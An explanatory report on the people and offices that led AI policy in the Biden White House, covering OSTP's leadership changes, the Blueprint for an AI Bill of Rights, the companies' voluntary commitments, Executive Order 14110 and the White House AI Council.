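# Who led AI policy in the Biden White House, 2021 to January 2025

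## The offices that made AI policy and who headed them

Several White House offices made federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) under President Joe Biden, who served from January 20, 2021 to January 20, 2025. The White House science office led this work at first. The chief of staff's office was leading it by the end, because Biden had signed an executive order (a written directive from the president to the government) that put a deputy chief of staff in charge of a council on AI.

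All these offices belong to the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for the president. *The Executive Office of the President*, a Congressional Research Service history (Relyea 2008), dates the group to 1939. Congress created some of its parts and presidents created others, and a few were brief experiments. A later president can revoke an executive order, but only Congress can repeal a statute, so an office's origin affects how long it can last. The budget office and the National Security Council are based on statutes, while the National Economic Council is based on a 1993 executive order, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. An executive order also created Biden's AI council.

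### What each office can do

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House science office. Its director advises the president and tries to coordinate the agencies that fund research. OSTP also houses the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI research and policy under a law of January 2021. OSTP mostly lacks the power to give agencies orders, though it has more power over research policy. Thomas (2022), in *Prabhakar Confirmed as OSTP Director*, reported that in August 2022 the office told all federal agencies to require, by 2026, free and immediate access to articles from research they fund. It had no comparable power over how the Department of Labor, for example, buys and uses software.

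The National Security Council (NSC) and the National Economic Council (NEC) coordinate policy across departments and run no programs of their own. Congress set up the NSC in 1947 as a committee of the president and senior cabinet members, though in everyday use the name means the staff who work for the national security adviser. The NEC coordinates economic policy. The councils' staffs bring the departments together, find out where they disagree, and take an agreed position or a set of options to the president. The Reagan Foundation's *How the White House Makes Policy* describes these councils as the managers of the policy process, and *Biden names Fed Vice Chair Lael Brainard as new head* (Rugaber and Boak, 2023) calls the NEC director "a key point person for coordinating policy."

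A coordinating office can have more influence than its formal description suggests, depending on who heads it. When Brian Deese left the NEC in February 2023, officials described his departure as the loss of a power center in the White House, according to Axios' *Deese departure leaves West Wing power vacuum* (2023). The job had given him free rein over economic policy, and he had used it to negotiate with senators and to get a once-niche idea about hidden consumer fees into the State of the Union address.

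The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more power than OSTP to make agencies comply. It prepares the president's budget, oversees how agencies carry it out, and issues instructions that agencies must follow. An agency may lose very little by ignoring an OSTP report, but ignoring an OMB memorandum brings it into conflict with the office that reviews its budget.

The chief of staff runs the White House itself, deciding who sees the president, which papers reach him, and which disputes go to him for a decision. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said in the Washington Examiner's *Jeff Zients feels the heat as new White House chief of staff* that the job has two parts, making the president realistic about what he can do and then implementing it. The deputy chief of staff for policy does much of this work on policy questions. The office publishes little under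 its own name, so its part in AI policy is harder to trace than OSTP's or OMB's. But neither the NSC nor the NEC can overrule the other, so someone closer to the president has to settle their disagreements.

Three other posts mattered for AI. The vice president ran no department but could convene people and speak for the administration. The domestic policy adviser headed a council like the NEC that covered subjects such as health, education and civil rights. The special adviser for AI, a post Ben Buchanan held from 2023, coordinated AI policy across the offices but headed none of them.

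### Confirmation, acting heads and ranks

The directors of OMB and OSTP need Senate confirmation. The president alone chooses the chief of staff and his deputies, the national security adviser, the NEC director and the domestic policy adviser. The White House's *President Biden Announces Key Members of his Economic Team* (2023) includes both kinds of appointment. Biden named Lael Brainard "to serve as" NEC director, but he could announce only his "intent to nominate" Jared Bernstein as chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, because that post requires confirmation. Brainard started a week later. Biden nominated Arati Prabhakar to head OSTP in June 2022, but the Senate did not confirm her until September 22, by a vote of 56 to 40.

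Biden first chose Neera Tanden to run OMB, a post that requires Senate confirmation, but she withdrew in March 2021 after scrutiny from Republicans and others, according to The Hill's *Shalanda Young confirmed as OMB director*. Two years later he made her domestic policy adviser, which did not require a Senate vote.

An "acting" head runs an office temporarily while it has no confirmed head. On inauguration day, Biden put acting heads, nearly all of them career civil servants, in charge of more than thirty agencies. The White House's full list, *President Joe Biden Announces Acting Federal Agency Leadership* (2021), includes Rob Fairweather at OMB but omits OSTP, which also had an acting director, Kei Koizumi. An acting head can do most of what a confirmed one can, but is politically weaker because everyone involved knows a successor is coming.

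OSTP, which led on AI in 2021 and 2022, spent about half of those two years without a confirmed head. It had acting directors for two periods totaling 360 days. OMB went almost fourteen months before the Senate confirmed Shalanda Young as director, but she had already been running it for all but the first two of those months.

Senior White House staff also hold one of three ranks, which are, from highest to lowest, assistant to the president, deputy assistant to the president, and special assistant to the president. People who hold these ranks are called "commissioned officers." The Joint Center's *Black Talent Initiative* counted 139 of them among the 474 people on the July 2022 staff list.

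Pay followed rank fairly closely. On the staff list for July 1, 2024, which the White House (2024) sent to Congress, Brainard and most other assistants to the president earned $180,000. Deputy assistants earned $155,000, and special assistants earned $121,500 or $139,500. Staff on loan from other agencies were exceptions, and one lawyer on loan to the counsel's office earned $251,258. Daniel Hornung rose through the ranks in the normal way. He was a special assistant for economic policy earning $132,500 on the list for June 30, 2023 (White House, 2023), and a year later he was a deputy assistant and a deputy director of the NEC.

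The same job title can carry different ranks in different offices. Jonathan Finer was the second-ranking official at the NSC, but he was an assistant to the president, the same rank as Brainard, who headed the NEC and whose deputies ranked one step lower.

Official documents often use an official's rank instead of the familiar title, which makes them hard to read without a key. Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 30, 2023), calls the national security adviser the "Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs" and the NEC director the "Assistant to the President for Economic Policy." The order made the deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, chair of the new White House AI Council. The council's members included the directors of OMB and OSTP and the vice president's chief of staff,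 but the order does not list the special adviser for AI as a member.

### Heads of office, January 2021 to January 2025

Sixteen people held the nine posts:

| Post | Holder | From | To | Senate vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff | Ron Klain | January 20, 2021 | February 7, 2023 | No |
| | Jeff Zients | February 8, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | No |
| Deputy chief of staff for policy | Bruce Reed | January 20, 2021 | January 20, 2025 | No |
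| OSTP director | Kei Koizumi (acting) | January 20, 2021 | June 2, 2021 | No, as acting head |
| | Eric Lander | June 2, 2021 | February 18, 2022 | Yes |
| | Alondra Nelson (acting) | February 18, 2022 | October 3, 2022 | No, as acting head |
| | Arati Prabhakar | October 3, 2022 | January 20, 2025 | Yes |
| National security adviser | Jake Sullivan | January 20, 2021 | January 20, 2025 | No |
| NEC director | Brian Deese | January 2021 | February 2023 | No |
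| | Lael Brainard | February 21, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | No |
| OMB director | Rob Fairweather (acting) | January 20, 2021 | March 23, 2021 | No, as acting head |
| | Shalanda Young (acting) | March 23, 2021 | March 2022 | No, as acting head |
| | Shalanda Young | March 2022 (vote on March 15) | January 20, 2025 | Yes |
| Vice president | Kamala Harris | January 20, 2021 | January 20, 2025 | No, elected |
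| Domestic policy adviser | Susan Rice, then Neera Tanden | January 2021; Tanden from May 2023 | May 2023; Tanden to January 20, 2025 | No |
| Special adviser for AI | Ben Buchanan | June 2023 | January 2025 | No |

Only Reed, Sullivan and Harris held one post from the first day to the last.

Zients succeeded Klain as chief of staff on February 8, 2023, although sources differ on the date. The Hill's *White House bids farewell to Klain* (2023) treated a ceremony on February 1 as the official handover, but an editors' note in the transcript of that event, *Remarks on the Resignation of Ronald A. Klain* (Biden, 2023), still calls Zients the "incoming" chief of staff. The February 8 date comes from the White House's *Press Gaggle by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre En Route Madison, WI* (2023), in which Jean-Pierre told reporters that Biden had given Klain a final thank-you the night before,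 after the State of the Union address, and that the staff were officially welcoming Zients "today." Zients had earlier led both OMB and the NEC, as Biden recalled at the ceremony.

The transition team announced Bruce Reed as deputy chief of staff on December 22, 2020, according to Axios' *Biden names Bruce Reed as deputy chief of staff* (2020). The 2023 order gives the title as "deputy chief of staff for policy."

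For OSTP, the exact days come mostly from Wikipedia's *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, which other sources partly support. A photo caption in FedScoop's *Eric Lander* also dates Lander's swearing-in to June 2. George Washington University's profile *Kei Koizumi* confirms that Koizumi was acting director but doesn't give the exact days. Prabhakar has two dates because she took office eleven days after the Senate's vote. The OSTP director is usually also the president's science adviser, but different people held the two jobs between Lander and Prabhakar. Nelson ran the office, and Francis Collins, a former head of the National Institutes of Health, advised the president, as Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander* reported.

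Biden announced Deese's resignation from the NEC on February 2, 2023, but Deese did not leave that day. On February 8 Jean-Pierre was still taking questions about who would step in once he left, and his farewell party was on February 15. The Federal Reserve's *Lael Brainard submits resignation as Vice Chair* (2023) gives the effective date of Brainard's resignation from the central bank as "on or around February 20," and the Economic Club of New York's *14th Director of the National Economic Council* (2023) gives February 21 as her first day at the NEC.

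The Senate confirmed Young as OMB's deputy director on March 23, 2021, by 63 votes to 37, and she served as acting director from then on, according to the White House's *President Biden Announces Nominations for the Office of Management and Budget* (2021). The Senate confirmed her as director a year later, by 61 votes to 36, according to Government Executive's *The Senate Confirms Biden's OMB Director* (2022).

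Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) dates Buchanan's term from June 2023 to January 2025. He is not on the 2023 or 2024 staff list. Those lists cover only the White House Office, one part of the Executive Office of the President, so the most likely explanation is that another office paid him.

### Which office led on AI, year by year

Before October 30, 2023, only the National AI Initiative Office, inside OSTP, had a formal mandate to coordinate AI policy across the government. Saying who "led" AI policy before then is therefore partly a judgment about who produced the main work.

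- 2021 and 2022: OSTP. It housed the National AI Initiative Office, and in October 2022 it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that Executive Order 14110 later cited as a step to build on.
- 2023: the lead passed from OSTP to the chief of staff's office. Buchanan became special adviser in June. In July Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders about the risks of AI, with Prabhakar and Tanden beside her, according to the White House. On October 30 Biden signed the order that gave Reed the chair of the AI Council.
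- 2024: the chief of staff's office, through the AI Council. Agencies spent the year carrying out the order, whose 180-day deadlines fell in late April and its one-year deadlines in late October.

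## The Office of Science and Technology Policy

OSTP led the administration's AI work in 2021 and 2022, and had four heads in that time. It had about 150 staff in six divisions. The technology division, which included the National AI Initiative Office, and the science and society division did most of the work on AI. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, headed the science and society division and led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The national security division also dealt with AI, and its first head under Biden, Jason Matheny, worked for the NSC at the same time.

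### Four heads in two years

Kei Koizumi ran OSTP as acting director until June 2021. He had worked there from 2009 to 2016, mainly on research budgets. He stayed at OSTP for all of Biden's term, according to George Washington University, and his later posts included chief of staff and principal deputy director for policy.

Biden announced his choice for director, the geneticist Eric Lander, on January 15, 2021, five days before taking office. Lander had long run the Broad Institute, a leading genetics research center. Biden also gave him a seat in the cabinet, which no earlier OSTP director had held. The Senate took more than four months to confirm him. *Eric Lander Takes Helm at OSTP* (Thomas, 2021) reported that senators from both parties had reservations about controversies Lander had caused and connections he had made at the Broad. Lander could have started at once as the president's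 science adviser, a post that needs no Senate vote, but he made no public remarks in that role while he waited.

The Senate confirmed Lander on May 28 by voice vote, so there is no vote count. The White House called the confirmation unanimous in *Scientists, Academics & Key Policymakers Applaud Dr. Lander's Senate Confirmation* (2021), although Thomas names six Republicans who registered their opposition. The release came out on June 1 and said Lander would be sworn in the next day, which supports June 2 as his first day. On June 10 the White House launched a task force on a National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared access to computing power and data.

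Lander resigned on February 7, 2022, just after Politico revealed that a White House investigation had found he mistreated OSTP staff, in breach of the administration's workplace policy. In his resignation letter, he admitted that some of his remarks to them had "crossed the line at times into being disrespectful and demeaning," Scientific American reported. Some of his clashes were with OSTP's lawyers over ethics, according to Thomas. One dispute concerned staff paid indirectly by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a prominent figure in technology policy. Both OSTP and Schmidt defended the arrangement. Schmidt had given $150 million to the Broad Institute in 2021.

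Lander was due to leave on February 18, according to FedScoop's *White House names OSTP interim director following Lander resignation*. On February 16, Biden divided Lander's job between two people. Francis Collins became "Acting Science Advisor to the President," and Nelson's title was "Performing the Duties of Director of OSTP," according to the White House's *President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership* (2022). Most accounts, including the table above, call her the acting director for short.

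OSTP did not explain the split when the journal Nature asked about it. Kenneth Bernard, an epidemiologist who had worked for several administrations, guessed that Collins might not have wanted to manage another office so soon after leaving the National Institutes of Health. Neal Lane, a former science adviser to Bill Clinton, said the two jobs belonged together and that the split could not be permanent.

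AI policy went to Nelson, who led it for seven and a half months without being the president's science adviser. The White House (2022) gave Collins mostly biomedical work, including a new health research agency and the search for a new head of the National Institutes of Health, while Nelson's list included "a people's Bill of Rights for automated technologies." She ranked as a deputy assistant to the president, one step below Lander, whose higher rank had given him more direct access to the Oval Office.

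Arati Prabhakar's appointment joined the two jobs again. She was an engineer who had run the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, under Clinton, and the Pentagon's advanced research agency under Barack Obama. Her nomination barely got through committee in July 2022. Senator Roger Wicker, its senior Republican, objected to her written answers on "right to life issues," apparently meaning abortion and fetal tissue research. He also raised her own link to Schmidt, whose philanthropy had supported a nonprofit she founded. In the full Senate, ten Republicans voted for her and Joe Manchin was the only Democrat to vote against her. The vote was probably on September 22, since Thomas reported on September 23 that it had happened the day before, though Social Science Space's *Arati Prabhakar Named as Lead of White House's OSTP* (2022) gives September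 20.

### The technology posts below the director

Biden never filled the post of chief technology officer (CTO), which Obama created in 2009 for a senior technology adviser within OSTP. By law, OSTP can have up to four Senate-confirmed associate directors, and the president can make the CTO one of them. Biden named no associate directors either, according to the American Institute of Physics' page on the *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, and relied on deputy directors instead.

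Biden seems to have planned at first to fill the CTO post, since the White House listed it among OSTP's priorities when Nelson took over. Eighteen months later, Axios (2023) reported that he still had not nominated anyone. The next CTO was Ethan Klein, whom the Senate confirmed during Donald Trump's second term. The National CIO Review's *Senate Confirms New Leaders for Nation's Tech and Cyber Strategy* describes his appointment as the first since 2021. The most senior technology official at OSTP under Biden was therefore the "principal deputy" CTO.

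| Post | Holder | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief technology officer | Vacant | January 20, 2021 | January 20, 2025 |
| Principal deputy CTO | Alexander Macgillivray | December 2021 | 2023, by August |
| | Deirdre Mulligan | 2023, by August | After October 2, 2023 |
| | Karen Kornbluh | After October 2, 2023 | January 2025 |
| Director, National AI Initiative Office | Lynne Parker | January 2021 | August 2022 |
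| | Unclear | August 2022 | 2023 |
| | Wade Shen | By October 2, 2023 | Unclear |
| | Deirdre Mulligan | Most likely after October 2, 2023 | Unclear |
| | Karen Kornbluh | Unclear | January 2025 |

Lynne Parker, a holdover from the Trump administration, had been a deputy CTO since 2019 and became founding director of the National AI Initiative Office when it opened in January 2021, in Trump's last weeks. FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker* describes the office's job as carrying out a national AI strategy, which meant increasing research investment, widening access to computing and data, setting technical standards, training a workforce and working with allies. Parker was on loan from the University of Tennessee and ran the office under Biden until she went back there in August 2022. She later returned to the White House under Trump, who chose her in December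 2024 to run his council of science advisers, as Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024) reported.

It is not clear who ran the initiative office straight after Parker. She had also been a deputy chief technology officer (CTO), and reports about her successor do not always separate the two posts. FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy* reports that Mulligan, a Berkeley professor who studies privacy and technology regulation, took over from Parker in February 2023. But Mulligan succeeded her as a deputy CTO, and was at first only a "principal adviser" to the initiative office.

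The White House's *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (2023) is the first firm evidence of a new director, Wade Shen. It also lists Ben Buchanan, the special adviser for AI, as an OSTP assistant director, and Mark Latonero as deputy director of the initiative office. Latonero came from NIST, where he had worked on a framework for managing AI risks. *OSTP Names Mark Latonero National AI Initiative Office Deputy Director* (Cooper, 2024) seems to place his appointment in June 2024, but that must be the date the page was republished, because he was on the staff list eight months earlier. The article also advertises a conference about priorities "for 2023 and beyond," so he most likely started in early 2023.

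Alexander Macgillivray, the first principal deputy CTO under Biden, had been general counsel at Twitter and a deputy CTO under Obama. Edwards (2021), in *Alexander Macgillivray Named OSTP Principal Deputy CTO*, reported that Macgillivray's first priority was to hire more technologists. He also led the White House's push for algorithmic transparency, according to FedScoop's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Alexander Macgillivray departs*. Mulligan succeeded him in 2023. By August of that year she had three deputies: Shen, Denice Ross and Austin Bonner. Ross had joined OSTP in 2021 as chief data scientist, and as a deputy CTO she worked on the technological capacity of federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to Executive Gov.

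Karen Kornbluh, Obama's ambassador to the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, followed Mulligan in both posts. Her biography, Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*, lists her as serving until January 2025, and Axios (2025) lists the same two jobs. Her start date is less certain. She started after October 2, 2023, when Mulligan was still principal deputy and Shen still directed the initiative office. She probably started well into 2024, because Mulligan seems to have directed the initiative office herself in between. The archived White House page on the technology team lists Mulligan in both posts and does not mention Kornbluh, apparently because nobody updated it after the handover.

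The initiative office kept working through these changes, partly because staff below the director stayed longer. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a senior policy adviser there for more than two years, co-chaired the task force on the research resource. She also oversaw the 2023 update of the government's plan for AI research and led work on a strategy for privacy-protecting technologies, according to the National Science Foundation, which later hired her.

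### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP published the Blueprint on October 4, 2022, the day after Prabhakar became director, but Nelson had led the work. She oversaw its drafting, its review by the public and other agencies, and its adoption, according to the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*. The center later employed her and has an interest in her reputation. Still, the White House had listed the project among her responsibilities in February, and she ran OSTP for nearly all of the period between then and publication. In November the White House (2022) also counted the launch among the achievements of OSTP's outgoing chief of staff, Marc Aidinoff.

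The Blueprint covers automated systems that could seriously affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan would be an example. It has five principles:

- Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before using it and keep monitoring it afterward, and they should be willing to withdraw it if it proves unsafe or doesn't work.
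- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. Systems should not treat people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and developers should check for this in the design stage as well as in use.
- Data privacy. Systems should collect only the data they need, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
- Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system is in use, and they should get an understandable account of how it contributed to a decision about them.
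- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. Where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and deal with a person instead. They should also be able to reach someone who can fix the problem when a system fails.

Despite its name, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights gave people no claims that a court could enforce. It included a notice that it was non-binding and was not US government policy. OSTP could hardly have done more alone, because it can't write regulations for companies or fine them. Dean Ball, who worked at OSTP early in Trump's second term, said in Statecraft's *How the Trump White House Really* that the office "has no formal power" and controls no budget. Outside research policy, the same was true under Biden. A bank that ignored all five principles broke no law unless its conduct also violated an existing statute, such as the one against discrimination in lending.

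The Blueprint influenced policy through other offices. When Mulligan joined OSTP, she said she wanted to advance the Blueprint's priorities on privacy and equity. The 2023 executive order cited it, and in March 2024 OMB issued binding rules on how federal agencies use AI. Nelson welcomed the rules, saying that with them the administration had "turned that blueprint into a foundation." The rules applied only to the government's own use of AI, so private employers and lenders still had no new duties.

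### OSTP under Prabhakar

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after Prabhakar took office, and much of her work on AI from then on was explaining the technology to Biden. In March 2023 she showed him ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office, according to Steven Levy's 2024 Wired profile of her. In June she sat beside him when he met AI experts in San Francisco.

In an Associated Press interview that August, which Fortune published as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, she said she and Biden had talked about AI several times. She said he was "laser-focused on understanding what it is and how people are using it" before he turned to the consequences.

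Prabhakar took a practical view of regulation. Asked whether AI models could be made explainable, she said they are opaque by nature and compared them to medicines. Nobody can predict exactly how a drug will act in one person's body, but clinical trials show enough about its safety and effectiveness for doctors to use it. She thought tests of AI could reach a similar point. Her worries included chatbots that help people build weapons and wrongful arrests of Black people after misuse of facial recognition. She welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies had made in July, but said the market put "a constraint on how far these individual companies can go." She said government had to act too, and she expected new measures to come "fast."

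Executive Order 14110 followed in October. Besides a seat on the White House AI Council, it gave Prabhakar a set of specific jobs with deadlines:

- Within 45 days, OSTP and OMB had to identify where the government most needed AI specialists and how it could hire them faster.
- Within 180 days, OSTP had to write a framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, so that they would screen orders for dangerous sequences. The concern was that AI could help someone design a pathogen.
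- Also within 180 days, the president's council of science advisers, which Prabhakar co-chaired, had to report on how AI could help research on major social and global problems.
- The OSTP director became vice chair of a council, under OMB's director, on how agencies use AI.

The DNA framework had more force than the Blueprint, even though OSTP wrote both. The order told agencies that fund life-science research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the framework. A supplier that refused would risk losing federally funded customers. OSTP published the framework in April 2024, on schedule.

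Kornbluh's biography credits her with leading the implementation of the whole order, but the order put Reed in charge of coordinating it, so she more likely led OSTP's share. Prabhakar spent part of 2024 making the public case for AI research. In June she held an event called "AI Aspirations," on research for public purposes. The speakers included the secretary of education, the head of the Food and Drug Administration and several members of Congress (Hendrix, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, 2024). On July 30 she discussed American AI innovation in a public conversation at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, which published the transcript as *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024).

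## The chief of staff's office, the special adviser for AI and the Vice President

The chief of staff's office took the lead on AI in the spring of 2023, several months before Biden formalized that role in an order. The office led meetings of senior officials on AI two or three times a week, according to a June 2023 report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. Biden's closest advisers also discussed AI regularly at their Saturday strategy sessions. Fortune (2023) reported on June 20 that the office, under Jeff Zients, was preparing federal actions on AI for the coming weeks.

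ChatGPT was probably the main cause. In the KTVZ report, a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, described a "wake-up call" inside the government after ChatGPT's release. AI had also become too broad for any one office. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Zients said that Biden raised AI in meetings on national security, the economy and civil rights. Those subjects belonged to three different White House councils.

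Biden told his staff "We can't move at a normal government pace," Zients recalled to the Associated Press. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) includes the remark in its account of how the White House prepared the order. As chief of staff, Zients was well placed to hurry people up. Ben Buchanan, the special adviser for AI, said in December 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, that the government "does move much faster" when Zients cares about something (*International AI Policy*, CSIS transcript, 2024).

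### Bruce Reed and the companies' commitments

Zients ran the whole White House, and much of the AI work went to Bruce Reed. Reed was the deputy chief of staff responsible for policy, though the White House staff list for July 2024 shows three deputy chiefs of staff with the same title. He had been Bill Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser and Biden's chief of staff when Biden was vice president.

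Reed had also worked on technology policy. From 2015 to 2020 he advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, and he was a lead negotiator of California's 2018 consumer privacy law. These details come from the nonprofit's announcement of his return after he left government, *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025). Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, was one of the outside experts Biden met in San Francisco in June 2023.

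The companies' voluntary commitments grew out of a White House meeting with four chief executives on May 4, 2023. Buchanan gave the sequence in an interview a year later, in the Washington AI Network's *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024). The White House raised the need for commitments in May, worked on them with the companies, and brought the companies back in July to announce them. Seven companies signed up on July 21: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their main promises, as described by Buchanan and in the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), were these:

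- Before releasing a system, they would test it for security threats and for social harms such as discrimination, and independent experts would do part of the testing.
- They would share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers.
- They would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against theft or sabotage by insiders.
- They would publish reports on their systems, and develop watermarks or similar ways to label AI-generated content.

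Nobody could enforce the companies' promises. Buchanan responded that the companies had made them to the public, which could read the test reports and judge for itself. He pointed to the lengthy reports released with Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude. But he said the government had no legal power to make companies publish details of their training data or watermark their output. Reed told Axios on the day of the announcement that government was "going to have to do a lot more."

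Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023, at an event that Zients held with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration later called the group "15 leading U.S. AI companies," although Cohere is Canadian and Stability is British. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported.

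Common Sense Media credits Reed with leading the government-wide effort behind both the commitments and the executive order. It had just hired him and so had reason to overstate his role, but its account fits the evidence from 2023. Reed attended the May meeting and spoke for the White House on the day of the announcement, and his office steered the policy meetings in between. It is less clear how much of the text he negotiated himself.

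### Ben Buchanan's post

Buchanan became special adviser in June 2023, after two years on the NSC staff. Sources do not give the exact day.

Sources place Buchanan in three different offices. The best evidence is OSTP's October 2023 staff list, which gives his full title there as "Assistant Director for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence." A March 2024 interview, The Cipher Brief's *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation*, calls him both an adviser to OSTP and special adviser. The host of the December 2024 CSIS event placed him in the chief of staff's office, and Buchanan did not correct him. The author biography on Penguin Random House's *Ben Buchanan* describes him as leading AI policy "with the National Security Council."

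Buchanan most likely sat formally in OSTP and worked for the chief of staff's office. This fits with the White House Office's 2023 and 2024 staff lists, which cover the chief of staff's own staff and don't include him. He could have moved after July 2024, which would make the CSIS description formally correct too. The publisher's biography probably refers to his earlier job or to his continuing work with NSC staff. His formal position mattered little to the people dealing with him, who knew him as the White House's AI adviser.

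As a coordinator, Buchanan could decide little alone. In interviews he repeatedly referred questions to the officials who had the authority. He left questions about antitrust to the Federal Trade Commission and those about election disinformation to a White House team under Caitlin Durkovich. When asked about Microsoft's deal with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, he said that Raimondo and the Commerce Department had taken the lead.

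Buchanan's work on energy for data centers shows what he could do. In late 2024 Biden assigned the chief of staff's office to study what stood in the way of building enough power for AI, and Buchanan took on the work. The CSIS host asked what tools he had, since private companies were paying for the data centers and many of the obstacles were state and local rules. Buchanan named two. One was convening people, as in September 2024, when Zients, the national security adviser and the NEC director met with AI companies, chipmakers, data center builders and utilities. The other was getting agencies to process permits faster. Neither let him change a rule, and the September meeting was called by three officials senior to him. On January 14, 2025, Biden signed an order directing the Defense and Energy departments to offer federal land for AI data centers.

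Buchanan had access, which matters a lot in a coordinating job. He was in the Oval Office when Biden discussed AI legislation with four senators the day after signing the executive order, and he joined the American delegation that met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

### Drafting Executive Order 14110

The White House was already working on an executive order when it announced the first voluntary commitments from companies. The order made part of them compulsory for the biggest developers. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry, to require those developers to share safety test results with the government. Buchanan said this did not limit what companies could build.

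Reed, Buchanan and Elizabeth Kelly stand out in accounts of the drafting. The Commerce Department said Kelly, a special assistant to the president for economic policy, had "played an integral role" in writing the order, according to AP's *Biden administration names a director of the new AI Safety Institute*. Buchanan called her "a key partner in the executive order." She left in February 2024 to run the AI Safety Institute, a new Commerce Department body that develops tests for AI systems. Barack Obama gave informal advice in 2023, talking with White House aides and technology executives at Biden's request.

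Biden took an unusual interest in the details. On October 26, 2023, he met with his aides in the Oval Office to go through the order, and the meeting lasted 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, according to Boak and O'Brien. His cabinet and his science advisers had each already discussed AI at two meetings. Reed watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with Biden at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and said it gave the president "plenty more to worry about." Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how three seconds of someone's voice could be turned into a whole fake conversation. These examples were part of the reason the order included provisions on labeling AI content.

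Labor and civil rights groups instead pushed for the order to deal with harms that algorithms were already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met with the White House. The finished order has sections on dangerous capabilities as well as on discrimination, workers and consumers, which helps explain why it runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register.

### The White House AI Council

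Section 12 of the order set up the White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' work on making AI policy, communicating it, dealing with industry and carrying it out on time. The council's remit was wider than the order's own list of tasks, because it covered AI policies in general, "including policies set forth in this order."

Besides Reed's post as chair, the White House text names 28 posts:

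| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments | The heads of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Agriculture, Commerce, Labor, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Transportation, Energy, Education, Veterans Affairs, and Homeland Security | 14 |
| Other agencies | The heads of the Small Business Administration, the Agency for International Development and the National Science Foundation; the director of national intelligence | 4 |
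| White House offices | The directors of OMB and OSTP, the national security adviser, the NEC director, the domestic policy adviser, the vice president's chief of staff, the director of the Gender Policy Council, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the national cyber director | 9 |
| Military | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 1 |

Interior was the only one of the fifteen cabinet departments not included among the members. Members could send someone in their place. The chair could also invite the heads of other agencies, including independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. The order's tasks for "agencies" did not otherwise bind those regulators.

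Reed could create subgroups of members or their stand-ins, and section 12 does not require him to consult the other members first. With 29 people on the council, most detailed work would have to happen in smaller groups, so this power gave him control over who worked on what. A different section required him to convene a task force on hiring AI specialists within 45 days. It included officials who were not on the council, such as the director of the government's personnel office, so it was not a subgroup.

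Reed could not overrule a cabinet secretary, though. Section 13 preserves each department's legal authority, and section 12 does not provide for votes or give the council a budget. His power came from the deadlines, his control of the agenda and his closeness to the president.

The council's meeting on January 29, 2024, shows how this worked. The order's 90-day deadline had fallen the day before, a Sunday. Reed convened the council on the Monday, and agencies reported that they had finished all the tasks due by then, according to the White House. It published a table of the completed work. The results included:

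- The Commerce Department required developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety test results, and to report any computing clusters large enough to train such systems.
- Commerce also proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies tell the government when foreign customers train the most powerful models.
- Nine agencies gave the Department of Homeland Security assessments of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as the electric grid.
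- The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, with 11 federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners.

Agency heads had a good reason to meet their deadlines, since they would otherwise have to explain the delay to the president's deputy chief of staff in front of colleagues. But the agencies judged their own work, and an action they reported as "completed" did not always change anything outside government. The reporting requirement applied to companies at once, while the cloud rule was only a proposal and would not bind anyone until Commerce issued a final version.

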